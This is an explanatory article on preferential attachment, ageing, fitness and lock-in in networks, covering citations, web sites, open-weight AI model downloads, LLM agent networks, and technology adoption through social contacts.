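$$x(t) = m\left[e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right].$$

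| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Relative fitness: the paper's appeal compared with other papers, including the effect of a growing literature |
| μ | Immediacy: sets how soon citations arrive, with the bulk coming by about $e^{\mu}$ days |
| σ | Longevity: a larger value spreads the citations over a longer period |
| m | Average number of references in a new paper, fixed at 30 for all papers |
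| Φ | The cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages |

For one paper from the Physical Review journals, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The equation then gives about 11 citations after one year, 230 after ten and 420 after thirty. As Φ approaches 1, the total approaches

$$x(\infty) = m\,(e^{\lambda} - 1),$$

which is about 500 for this paper. The lifetime total depends only on λ, but very steeply. It is 52 citations at λ = 1, 192 at λ = 2 and 573 at λ = 3.

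The growth rate behind the equation shows why no paper can dominate permanently. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda\,(x+m)\,P(t),$$

where P(t) is the rate at which Φ rises. Preferential attachment is still there, since x + m grows with the number of citations, but P(t) adds up to exactly 1 over a paper's whole life. The logarithm of x + m can therefore rise by no more than λ in total. In the Barabási–Albert model, the percentage growth of an old node also slows down, but only as 1/(2t), and these amounts add up to infinity. Once a paper's total is finite, its share tends to zero as other papers go on collecting citations.

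This applies to whatever ages, which may be a product rather than the company that makes it. A company whose products each fade after a few years can stay ahead if it keeps releasing the best new one. Ageing gives rivals repeated chances to overtake it but doesn't guarantee that any will.

The equation separates speed from final size, so an early ranking can be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared papers with λ close to 1 from three journals. Papers in *Cell* initially gained citations faster than those in *Physical Review B*, but their totals had largely converged after twenty years. Papers that had equal counts after two years went on to diverge. The same distinction explains why *Cell*'s impact factor, a measure based on recent citations, fell between 1998 and 2008. The expected lifetime total of its papers had risen from 366 citations in 1996 to 573 in 2005, but the citations were arriving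 later.

The model predicts ordinary papers well. When Wang and colleagues fitted it to the first five years of citations for Physical Review papers from the 1960s, 93.5 percent of the papers were within the predicted range 25 years later. The exceptions matter more for dominance. The equation cannot produce a revival, such as the surge in citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after publication. Reia and Fontanari examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) and argued that such models are very likely to fail for the most cited papers, even with ten years of data. Over fifty years these papers clearly stood apart from the rest, but their early citations had shown no distinctive pattern.

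## What data on the web, citations and open AI models show

Whether a leading node's share of links grows or shrinks depends largely on the attachment exponent α, which researchers can estimate in any network with dated links. Many estimates are near 1 or somewhat below it. But they are less reliable than they look, because a high-quality node has many links and keeps gaining more whether or not links attract further links.

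### Estimating the exponent

Jeong, Néda and Barabási (2003), in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, proposed recording the degree of every node at some date, counting the new links each node receives over a short period such as the next year, and averaging these counts over nodes of equal degree. The period has to be short because the combined pull of all nodes changes as the network grows, so nodes of the same degree attract links at different rates in different years.

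Suppose papers with 10 citations receive 0.5 new ones on average in the following year. If papers with 100 citations receive 5, their growth is proportional to their citations, and the exponent α is 1. If they receive 3.2, about 6.3 times as many as the first group, α is about 0.8, because 10 to the power 0.8 is about 6.3.

Few nodes have very high degrees, so the averages fluctuate most where they matter most for dominance. Jeong and colleagues therefore added up the rates for all degrees from 0 to k. If the rate rises as $k^\alpha$, this running total rises as $k^{\alpha+1}$, which gives a smoother curve to fit. They obtained these values:

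| Network | Nodes | α |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (networks run by separate operators) | 12,409 | 1.05 |
| Citations to physics papers from 1988 | 1,736 | 0.95 |
| Film actors who appeared together | 392,340 | 0.81 |
| Co-authors in neuroscience | 209,293 | 0.79 |

The internet value comes from a single year, and the others are averages over several years with an uncertainty of about 0.1. Exponents near 0.8 should make very large hubs rare, yet the actor and co-author networks have degree distributions close to a power law. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this is because most new links in these two networks connect people who are already there. Among actors, α was close to 1 for such links and between 0.7 and 1 for newcomers' links. Links between existing nodes also help old hubs keep their share, because neither end goes to a newcomer.

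In *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) compared 47 networks, from Netflix ratings to Wikipedia edits. They took the first 75 percent of each network's links and fitted the number of links a node received afterwards as a power of the number it already had. The exponent was below 1 in 70 percent of the networks and above 1 in the rest.

| Exponent below 1 | Exponent above 1 |
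|---|---|
| Ratings of films and products | Songs listened to |
| Messages and email | Meetings between people |
| Online friendships and followers | Co-authorship in computer science |
| Tags on web sites and papers | Edits to Wikipedia |
| Edits to most smaller wikis | Comments and forum posts |

The exponent for co-authorship is on the opposite side of 1 from the neuroscience result. One possible reason is that Kunegis and colleagues count every repeated collaboration as a new link. They also add 0.1 to every count before fitting, because many nodes receive no new links and zero has no logarithm. A different constant could shift the exponents, so it is hard to say which side of 1 a borderline network is on.

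Kunegis and colleagues also looked for signs of a takeover in the networks with exponents above 1 by comparing each network's largest hub with its number of nodes. Networks with exponents of about 1.3 to 1.5 tended to have relatively large hubs, but the agreement was only moderate. It disappeared for exponents close to 1, as one would expect from Krapivsky and Krioukov's calculations.

### Quality that looks like attachment

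Suppose existing links do not attract new ones. Good web pages gain 10 links a year and ordinary pages gain 1, because of their content. After five years, the good pages have 50 links and the ordinary pages have 5. In the sixth year, the good pages start with ten times as many links and gain ten times as many new ones, so the method above gives an α of exactly 1.

Following individual pages reveals the mistake. A good page gained 10 links in the year when it started with 10 and again in the year when it started with 40, so its growth didn't depend on its degree. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, turned this idea into a general statistical method. They assume that a node's chance of getting the next link is proportional to

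$$A_k \times \eta_i,$$

where $A_k$ is the pull of degree k and $\eta_i$ is the fitness of node i. The method estimates a separate $A_k$ for each degree or narrow range of degrees, without assuming that the pull is a power of k. So many free values could fit almost anything, so the method penalises jagged curves and extreme fitness values. It sets the strength of the penalties by checking how well the first three quarters of the links predict the last quarter.

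In two simulated networks whose nodes differed in fitness, ignoring fitness made the error in the estimated attachment curve about four times as large in one and ten times as large in the other. Pham and colleagues then applied the method to posts on Facebook users' walls from 2007 to 2009. Preferential attachment and fitness both affected how many posts a user received, but fitness had the larger effect. The attachment curve also flattened at high degrees, perhaps because people can keep up only so many acquaintances. On the flat part, having more posts no longer helped a user gain new ones faster.

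Correcting for fitness doesn't always have this effect. *PAFit* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2017) found that network scientists differed in fitness, but that even after accounting for this, they attracted collaborators nearly in proportion to how many they'd had before.

Mark Newman found in *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks* that scientists gain collaborators in proportion to the number they already have, except that those with many collaborators gain fewer than this rule predicts. That shortfall could be an error of method. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2015) showed in *PAFit* that Newman's procedure underestimates how strongly high-degree nodes attract new links, even in simulated data where attraction keeps rising with degree. A simple correction removed the problem and reduced the average squared error from 0.168 to 0.016. Jeong's method had an error of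 0.337 on the same data, mainly because it uses links from only one short period.

The joint method also assumes that fitness never changes. If a site improves over the years, its growth will speed up as its links accumulate, and the method will count at least some of that speedup as an effect of attachment.

### Competition within categories of web sites

The web as a whole includes many sites that do not compete with one another, such as newspapers and wedding photographers. Pennock, Flake and colleagues (2002), in *Winners don't take all*, therefore studied categories separately. In their model, a new link goes to a site in proportion to the site's existing links with probability q, and to a site picked uniformly at random otherwise. If each new site brings m links, a site with k incoming links grows on average as

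$$\frac{dk}{dt} = q\,\frac{k}{t} + (1-q)\,\frac{m}{t}.$$

For a large site, the first term dominates, so the site's links grow roughly as $t^q$ and its share falls as $t^{-(1-q)}$. The last column below applies this to their estimates of q.

| Category | q | Fraction of its share that a large site keeps after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.99 | 93% |
| Consumer electronics | 0.94 | 66% |
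| Health | 0.75 | 18% |
| Weddings | 0.65 | 9% |
| Photographers | 0.38 | 1% |

An established publication site can therefore hold its position for a very long time, while a leading photographer's site soon becomes one among many. Pennock and colleagues note that a much better newcomer can still rise quickly in any category, as Google did. They made their estimates from the distribution of links at one time, so the estimates depend on the model being right. The model also rules out growth faster than in proportion to size, so they could not have used it to detect a category that one site was coming to dominate.

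### The dispute over power laws

Barabási and Albert's original evidence for preferential attachment was the power law in the degrees of real networks. But other processes can also generate power laws, and many networks may not have one.

The main alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. On a plot with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, while a log-normal curves slowly downwards. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the slope steepens by about 0.6 for every tenfold increase in degree, which is easy to miss when the tail has only a few dozen nodes. But the difference grows with the size of the network. As a network grows from a million nodes to a billion, its largest hub grows about twelvefold under this log-normal and a hundredfold under a power law with a tail exponent of 2.5.

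Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly a thousand data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. They asked whether a power law was statistically plausible for each network's high degrees, whether it fitted better than a log-normal and other alternatives, and whether its exponent was between 2 and 3. Only 4 percent of the networks met the strictest criteria. For most of the networks, a log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law. The evidence for a power law was weak at best in social networks, while a few technological and biological networks clearly met the criteria.

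Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free Networks Well Done* that nobody should expect a pure power law in real data. Their definition only requires the degree distribution to approach a power law at high degrees, apart from factors that change very slowly, and by that standard scale-free networks are not rare. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2021) argued in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* that the limited size of real networks distorts their tails. They examined about 200 networks and found that many, including protein and hyperlink networks, changed with size as a truncated power law should, although transport networks and some social networks did not.

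Much of the disagreement is thus about how strict the definition should be. It has limited bearing on dominance, because the largest hub's share tends to zero under a log-normal and under any power law with τ above 2. The shape of the distribution also does not determine the growth rule. Sidney Redner found that physics papers gain citations at a rate nearly proportional to the number they already have, especially below 150. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) accepts this measurement but argues that the resulting citation counts are still log-normal.

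### An experiment with parallel worlds

Observational data contain only one history of each network, so they can't show how much early luck contributed to the current leader's position. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of the same market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually called the Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download as many as they liked.

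The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate worlds, where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second, in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

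In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and showing the songs in a ranked column increased the inequality further. The hits also differed from world to world. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts reports that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. Still, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

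Participants were assigned to worlds at random, so this is causal evidence that visible popularity breeds further popularity. The random final rankings resemble repeated runs of the Pólya urn, with differences in fitness added. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts inverted the displayed download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of the falsely promoted songs then did become popular, but some of the best songs recovered over time.

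### Who supplies open AI models

Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, offer a more recent test. Most developers distribute them through the platform Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads there from June 2020 to August 2025.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads of open AI models. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion then led thousands of users to publish their own adapted versions, and the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half. By 2025 the three American companies had only a marginal share. Concentration then began to rise again. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen received 14 percent of downloads of models released in the year to August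 2025, and Longpre and colleagues think this may be the start of a new consolidation.

At that point the market was still far from concentrated. The largest account, with a 16.4 percent share, belonged to a community that repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek followed with 9.6 percent. The published shares of the ten largest accounts imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between about 460 and 570, roughly what a market of 20 equal-sized developers would have. These figures understate the influence of DeepSeek and Qwen to the extent that people downloaded their models in repackaged form.

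Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. This is reasonable as a measure of real use, but it favours newcomers by removing any advantage that an old model might keep. A developer can hold its share in these data only by continuing to release new models that people want.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has data up to March 2026 and finds much higher concentration. It tracks a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models, leaving out image generators and models used mainly for search and classification. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, or 46 percent of all downloads in the group, and Meta's Llama had 476 million.

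The turnover is clearest in derivatives, the adapted models that other people build on a base model:

| Developer | Highest share of new derivatives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% | December 2023 |
| Meta | 44% | August 2024 |
| Qwen | 69% | February 2026 |

Three developers have led in little more than two years. The first two lost the lead, but the latest leader, Qwen, has the largest share so far. Qwen's 69 percent of new derivatives and Meta's remaining 11 percent put the index at at least about 4,880, close to its value for two developers with equal shares.

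Shares change even faster on inference services, which run the models for customers. Lambert and Brand measured each developer's share of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, on OpenRouter, which lets customers switch between models. Their data cover the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's fell from 76 percent in June 2025 to 31 percent in January 2026. By then the phone maker Xiaomi had risen from zero to 27 percent with a model released a month earlier. But in the derivative counts, Meta kept about a tenth of the market despite releasing few new models. Someone who has built tools around Meta's Llama models has a reason to keep using them, whereas an inference customer can send the next request to a different model.

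Lambert and Brand also observe that Chinese models lead by much less in performance than in adoption. Their explanation is that users tend to pick the best model available, so a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in use. This resembles the rule in which newcomers compare several candidates and choose the fittest, which concentrates links but lets each winner lead for only a limited time. The succession from Mistral to Meta to Qwen fits that rule, although three leaders are too few to test it. Qwen has also renewed its appeal with major releases in September 2024, April 2025 and February 2026.

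### The life of a single model

In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) took the ageing equation that Wang and colleagues developed for citations and fitted it to individual models. They replaced citations with fine-tunes (versions of a base model that someone has trained further) and measured time in months. They set the constant m to 1, so a base model's lifetime number of fine-tunes is $e^\lambda - 1$, where λ is its relative fitness. A model with a λ of 7 would end up with about 1,100 fine-tunes, and one with a λ of 10 would end up with about 22,000.

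Fine-tunes and downloads of open AI models are concentrated in a very small share of the models. Of 4,121 base models, 52 (1.26 percent) account for 80 percent of all fine-tunes. Of about 714,000 models, 249 account for 80 percent of downloads. This concentration doesn't require one dominant developer, since the 52 models may come from many companies.

The equation described most base models reasonably well, but for a minority with sudden jumps the fitted values were meaningless. Some had a λ above 100,000, which would imply a number of fine-tunes with more than 43,000 digits. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Bhandari and colleagues used the first 20 days of downloads of DeepSeek's R1 to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand list 24.8 million downloads as of May 2026, more than a year later, so the forecast was at least fifty times too high. A very popular model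 that will soon fade and a less popular one that will last can have nearly the same download curve at first, so 20 days of data are not enough to distinguish them.

Even a good fit would not show that popular base models attract fine-tunes because they are popular, since attachment in proportion to past fine-tunes is an assumption of the equation. Testing that would require the joint method of Pham and colleagues, or an experiment with parallel worlds like the Music Lab's.

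### AI agents that choose their own contacts

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tests for the same mechanism among language-model agents that communicate with one another. Each agent holds one piece of the evidence needed to answer a question. One agent writes a paragraph to persuade another to work with it. The second agent decides whether to accept and how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to devote to the contact. The abstract mentions 100 agents, but the default settings produce about 54 on average, because each run starts with four and adds a new one in about half of its 100 steps.

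Each run has two types of agent, which differ in their underlying model or in the role their instructions give them. A type's influence is the amount of communication that other agents grant it, divided by the amount it grants to others. When the types differed only in their models, the stronger one generally had more influence, as GPT-4.1 did over GPT-4.1 mini. But agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model.

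Zhang and Krishnamurthy interpret these patterns as preferential attachment, but they built part of it into the procedure. A program, rather than the agents, picks the candidates for each meeting, and it favours whichever type has accumulated more communication so far. With the default settings, past communication accounts for about 80 percent of the weight in this choice, and the number of agents of each type accounts for the rest. The agents decide only how to respond once introduced. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compare their network with a random graph, but not with runs in which all agents are equally likely to meet, which would show how much the agents' own decisions add. They also do not estimate an attachment exponent.

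The differences between types, which are closer to fitness than to attachment, are better supported because the program assigns types at random. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' average responses, each type's share of communication settles at the same value whatever happened early on, unlike in the Pólya urn, where the early draws determine the final shares.

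Which agents become central affects the quality of the answers. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents talk for five more rounds, reliable central agents spread correct answers and unreliable ones spread false claims. Reducing the weight of messages from explainers to verifiers modestly improved accuracy where the less capable agents had become central. Where the capable agents were central, weakening their advantage made the answers worse.

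## Adoption and imitation through local contacts

Whether one product comes to dominate a network of users depends heavily on whose choices each user responds to. If everyone responds to each product's total number of users, one product tends to dominate. If people respond only to their own contacts, a smaller rival can survive where its users are mostly linked to one another.

### Lock-in

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall speculated that if several firms all had increasing returns, whichever got a good start would take the market. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* recounts that Marshall left open which firm that would be, and that the economist W. Brian Arthur later addressed the question by treating market growth as a process subject to small random events.

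Lamberson (2016), in *Winner-take-all or long tail*, sets out the simplest version of Arthur's model. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them like A better and half like B better, and they arrive in random order. The value of a technology to a buyer is

$$U = p + w\,n,$$

where p is the buyer's own liking for it, n is the number of people who already use it, and w is the extra value that each of them adds. At first n is small and everyone buys the technology they like, so A's lead moves up or down by one as if by the toss of a coin.

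Suppose buyers who like B will switch to A once A is 100 users ahead, and vice versa. The lead follows a random walk, so it is certain to reach 100 in one direction or the other, and on average this takes 100², or 10,000, buyers. After that everyone buys the leading technology and its share tends to 100 percent, an outcome Arthur calls lock-in.

If 51 percent of buyers prefer A, A wins 98 percent of the time when it takes a lead of 100 to lock in the market, but only 60 percent of the time when a lead of 10 is enough. Stronger network effects therefore make the winner harder to predict, because the market locks in before the majority's preference has time to show. The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose A's fans would switch only if B were 150 users ahead, while B's fans would switch if A were 50 ahead. A is then worth more to buyers as a whole, but B still wins a quarter of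 the time. Arthur (1983) added in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that standard policy measures cannot always shift market shares once they have locked in.

The proof requires each additional user to raise a technology's value by at least some minimum amount. If the benefit levels off before it outweighs personal taste, both groups keep buying their favourites. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that the two thresholds push the random walk back instead of trapping it. The lead then stays within fixed bounds, and each technology's share tends to one half.

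### Products that some buyers never consider

Many markets with network effects have not locked in to a single product. In 2015 Chrome had 34.7 percent of the American market for web browsers, Internet Explorer 28.3 percent and Safari 20.3 percent. Lamberson argues that this happens because buyers first rule out most of the options and only then pay attention to popularity. Someone shopping for a camera might filter an online shop's list by price and resolution, then pick the best-selling camera left.

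In Lamberson's simulation, 100 products and 10,000 buyers have random positions in a square that represents two product characteristics. Each buyer considers only the products within a certain distance of an ideal point, and this distance varies by buyer. Among these, the buyer weighs closeness to the ideal against past sales. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Buyers' behaviour | Leader's share | Products with at least 0.1% of sales |
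|---|---|---|
| Consider everything, and popularity matters | 96% | 11 |
| Consider only products close enough to their ideal, and popularity matters | 38% | 49 |
| Consider everything, but popularity does not matter | 3% | nearly all 100 |

In the first row, the other products made all their sales to the first 750 buyers, so their shares would shrink towards zero if the market kept growing. In the second row, the small products keep their shares as more buyers arrive, because some buyers will not accept the leader however popular it becomes. The distribution of shares resembles a power law, with a few hits and a long tail of small products.

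The number of products and the spread of tastes had little effect on this pattern, but how far buyers were willing to look had a large effect. When even the fussiest buyers accepted anything within about half the width of the square, the top three products had shares of 70, 16 and 10 percent. The shares were nearly even when no buyer looked further than a tenth of the width.

### Contacts instead of totals

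Lamberson's buyers all see the same sales figures, but for many products people care more about whether their own friends or colleagues use them. Lee, Lee and Lee (2006) argued in *Reconsideration of the Winner-Take-All Hypothesis* that customers may then show "local bias", adopting a lagging technology because their acquaintances use it even though most other people use its rival.

Lee, Lee and Lee simulated a family of networks devised by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz. The users stand in a ring, each linked to the nearest few on either side, and a program then redirects each link to a random user with a fixed probability. If no links are redirected, the network is highly clustered, meaning that a user's contacts are mostly linked to each other, and it takes many steps to cross the ring. If every link is redirected, there is little clustering and all users are a few steps apart. Redirecting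 a small number of links can create shortcuts across the ring while leaving most of the clustering in place. *Winner does not take all* (Huotari, Järvi and colleagues, 2016) reports that Lee, Lee and Lee found a takeover was less likely in more clustered networks, even when shortcuts kept all users close together.

Lee and Song (2003), in *Network Topology and Standards War*, studied a rival that arrives late. Most of their simulated users are reluctant to adopt anything until a large enough fraction of their friends has done so, and a few enthusiasts start the process. The second product enters at step 10 and is no better than the first. Typical runs looked like this:

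| Links redirected | Steps until everyone has adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Both products survive |
| 10% | 14 | The first product takes everything |
| All | 11 | The first product takes everything |

Averages over 200 runs followed the same pattern. When 10 percent of links are redirected, about 73 percent of the ring's triangles of mutual friends remain intact (0.9 cubed), yet the late rival has almost no chance. In this model, the shortcuts seem to matter more than the loss of clustering, because the first product spreads through them nearly everywhere before the second arrives. *Incompatible Entry in Small-World Networks* (2005) also concludes that entry is easier when customers are more steps apart. The emphasis differs from that of Lee, Lee and Lee, whose two technologies started at the same time.

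Lee and Song's example is instant messaging. By August 1999, AOL's two services had 18 million and 10.4 million American users, and Microsoft had only just launched a competitor. The economist Hal Varian said in 2001 that AOL had nearly locked up the market. But by April 2002, Microsoft's service had 29.1 million visitors and AOL's main one had 31.5 million. AOL estimated that its users kept lists of about 20 to 50 people, so most of its users didn't matter to any given user. Microsoft's growth fits the model, but Microsoft could also promote its service to 40 million holders of its email accounts, and many people used more than one service at once.

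### Thresholds and clusters that resist

A simpler rule shows exactly when a group of users can hold out. Each user switches to a new product once at least a fraction q of that user's contacts has switched. The threshold q depends on the quality of the two products. If a shared product is worth a per contact when it is the new one and b when it is the old one, switching pays as soon as the fraction of contacts who have switched reaches

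$$q = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A threshold of 0.4 therefore means that the new product is worth 1.5 times as much per contact as the old one.

A cluster of users resists the new product if every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of their contacts inside the cluster. Even if everybody outside switches, less than a fraction q of each member's contacts will be using the new product. Conversely, if the spread stops before reaching the whole network, less than a fraction q of each remaining user's contacts have switched. More than a fraction 1 − q have not, so the remaining users form one or more resistant clusters.

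With q = 0.4, each member needs more than 60 percent of their contacts inside the group. If everyone in an office has ten contacts, seven of them colleagues, then only 30 percent of a member's contacts can switch from outside, and the old product survives. If one member has only six colleagues among her ten contacts, however, she reaches 40 percent when her four outside contacts switch, and she switches too. A colleague with seven contacts inside, including her, now has four contacts who use the new product and also switches. One member with too few contacts inside can therefore lead the whole group to switch, even if all the others would otherwise have kept the old product.

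The rule also explains why a better latecomer does well in a ring and badly in a random network. Where two products meet in a ring, users at the border have half of their contacts on each side. Any new product with q below one half, which means any that is even slightly better, can advance user by user around the whole ring. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts and already uses the old product, a few scattered early users of the new one are rarely linked to the same person, so most people have at most one contact in ten using it, well short of 40 percent.

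Lee and Song found the same contrast when they let the late entrant offer an extra benefit, such as a lower price. In the ring, an entrant that arrived as late as step 35 could take every customer from the incumbent if the benefit was large enough. When all links were redirected, an entrant that arrived at step 15 failed at every size of benefit they tried. Clustering protects small products from equally good rivals, but it also lets a better product get established and then spread.

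An analysis of an online social network, summarised in Columbia Business School's *network effects*, found that people were more likely to adopt if more of their contacts had, and more so if those contacts were densely linked to each other. Friends tend to resemble one another, however, so some may have adopted for similar reasons rather than because of each other. The threshold rule assumes that people use only one product, but *Competition and dual users in complex contagion processes* (2018) points out that some use the old and new technologies at the same time. This would let members of a cluster try the new one without losing touch with each other.

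### Two competing games consoles

Huotari and colleagues used the competition between Microsoft's Xbox 360 and Sony's PlayStation 3 from November 2005 to June 2013 to test local bias. The Xbox went on sale a year earlier, was cheaper at first and always had more games. It should have won under Arthur's model, but the PlayStation ended up with more buyers.

In simulations by Huotari and colleagues, 10,000 buyers represent about 154 million real ones. Actual sales figures determine how many buy each month, and the model determines which console they choose. Buyers compare consoles by game quality and number of users, each relative to price. Depending on the version of the simulation, they either judge all 2,074 games by their review scores or give extra weight to recent releases, and they count either all users or only their own contacts.

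| How buyers judge games | Which users they count | Runs in which the PlayStation leads | Squared error, relative to the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By review scores | All | 0% | 100% |
| With more weight on new games | All | 0% | 100% |
| By review scores | Own contacts | 0% | 78% |
| With more weight on new games | Own contacts | 94.4% | 0.14% |

The last model's estimate of a console's cumulative sales is typically off by about 1.7 million units. If its buyers ignore other users, the PlayStation still leads, but its simulated sales are far too high. Huotari and colleagues conclude that newer games gave the PlayStation its advantage. The Xbox's larger user base would have cancelled that advantage if buyers had considered all users, but only reduced it when buyers considered just their own contacts.

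The improvement in fit is very large, but it comes from one market with one outcome, and Huotari and colleagues chose the network that fitted best. In that network, each buyer has 20 contacts and about 60 of the 100,000 links are shortcuts. With more than 20 contacts, the chance that the PlayStation leads falls quickly. Each simulated buyer represents about 15,000 real ones, so the 20 contacts cannot be interpreted as a person's number of friends. The results are good evidence that buyers did not simply follow the larger user base, but weaker evidence about the structure of their social network.

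### Random copying and fixation

A takeover can also happen by chance alone. Suppose a fixed population of N users is evenly split between two equally good products, and at each step a random user copies another random user. Each product's share is equally likely to rise or fall at each step, until one product reaches 100 percent. After that, there is no one left to copy the other product from. Biologists call this outcome fixation.

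When users repeatedly choose again and can copy anyone, shares keep drifting until one product has every user. A product's chance of reaching this point, called fixation, equals its starting share. From an even split among N users, fixation takes on average about 0.69N choices per user. That is about 7 each for ten users and 690,000 each for a million, so random copying can easily produce a monopoly in a small group but hardly ever does in a large market. In the Pólya urn, each added ball represents a newcomer's permanent choice, so shares settle and no product ever takes over completely.

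The direction of copying matters as well. Suppose a star network has a centre linked to 100 outer nodes, and only the centre starts with product A. If a random node copies one of its contacts at each step, A has a 50 percent chance of spreading to every node, because the outer nodes can copy only the centre. If a random node instead passes its product to one of its contacts, A's chance is about 1 in 10,000, because the outer nodes keep replacing the centre's product with their own.

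The Moran process, a standard model in evolutionary biology, adds a difference in quality. Each step has two parts:

1. Pick one individual to reproduce. A newcomer type is r times as likely to be picked as a resident.
2. Let its copy replace another individual at random.

In a mixed population, the newcomer's next change is a gain rather than a loss with odds of r to 1, however many copies it has. This makes its progress a random walk with a constant bias, and a single newcomer reaches fixation with probability

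$$\rho = \frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}.$$

In a large population, a type that is 10 percent better than the residents (an advantage of 1.1) has about a 9 percent chance of fixation if it starts with one individual. When it dies out, it nearly always does so while it is still rare. If it starts with 20 individuals, its chance of fixation is 85 percent.

In 2005 Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak extended the process to networks, where a copy can replace only a contact of the individual that produced it. They defined a node's temperature as the sum, over its contacts, of the chance that a contact's copy lands on that node. In a ring where everyone has two contacts, each node has a temperature of one half plus one half, or 1. In the star with 100 outer nodes, the centre has a temperature of 100 and each outer node 0.01. They proved in their isothermal theorem that the odds of a gain stay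 at r to 1 throughout if and only if all nodes have the same temperature. The chance of fixation is then the same as in a mixed population. Rings, square lattices without boundaries and complete networks all meet this condition, so their shapes do not affect the newcomer's chance of fixation, though they do affect how long fixation takes.

The star does not meet this condition. To spread from one outer node to another, a newcomer has to be copied to the centre and then outwards, and its advantage helps at both stages. In a large star the odds therefore become r² to 1, or 1.21 to 1, and the chance of fixation for a newcomer at a random node rises to 1 − 1/1.21, about 17 percent.

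This result depends on the order of the two parts of each step. Suppose a random individual dies first and its contacts then compete to fill the vacant place, with the newcomer type r times as likely to win as a resident:

| Order of events | Large mixed population | Large star |
|---|---|---|
| An individual reproduces, then its copy replaces a contact | 9% | 17% |
| An individual dies, then its contacts compete to replace it | 9% | close to 0 |

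Under the second order, an outer newcomer is replaced by a copy of the centre as soon as it dies. It can spread only if the centre dies before it does, and it must then compete with all the other outer nodes to fill the centre's place. A customer who drops one product and then looks at what friends use resembles the second order more than the first, so the 17 percent figure is no reason to expect well-connected individuals to help better products win.

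### Coexistence on a growing network

In many real networks, users choose between options once, when they join. *Coexistence in Preferential Attachment Networks* (Antunović, Mossel and Rácz, 2016) models this choice. Each newcomer links to m existing nodes by preferential attachment, then becomes red or blue depending on how many of those m nodes are red. If a newcomer copies one of its contacts at random, the long-run share of red is random and can take any value between 0 and 1, much as in the Pólya urn. Under any other rule, the share settles at one of a few fixed values.

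To find them for m = 3, write z for red's share of all link-ends. If newcomers adopt the majority colour of their three contacts, the chance that the next one becomes red is

$$R(z) = 3z^2(1-z) + z^3 = 3z^2 - 2z^3.$$

Red's share tends to rise when R(z) is greater than z and to fall when it is smaller. At z = 0.6, R(z) is 0.648, so red tends to gain, and it keeps gaining until it takes over. When red's share is below one half, blue takes over in the same way.

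Now suppose that each newcomer goes against the majority with some small probability. Applying the formula of Antunović and colleagues gives these results:

| Newcomers who go against the majority | Long-run share of the leading colour |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% |
| One in six or more | 50% |

In general, a colour can take over only if a newcomer whose contacts all have that colour is certain to adopt it. If such a newcomer has any chance of adopting the other colour, the other colour keeps a positive share, though that share may be tiny. The shape of the network matters much less, since the same results hold when newcomers link to existing nodes uniformly at random.

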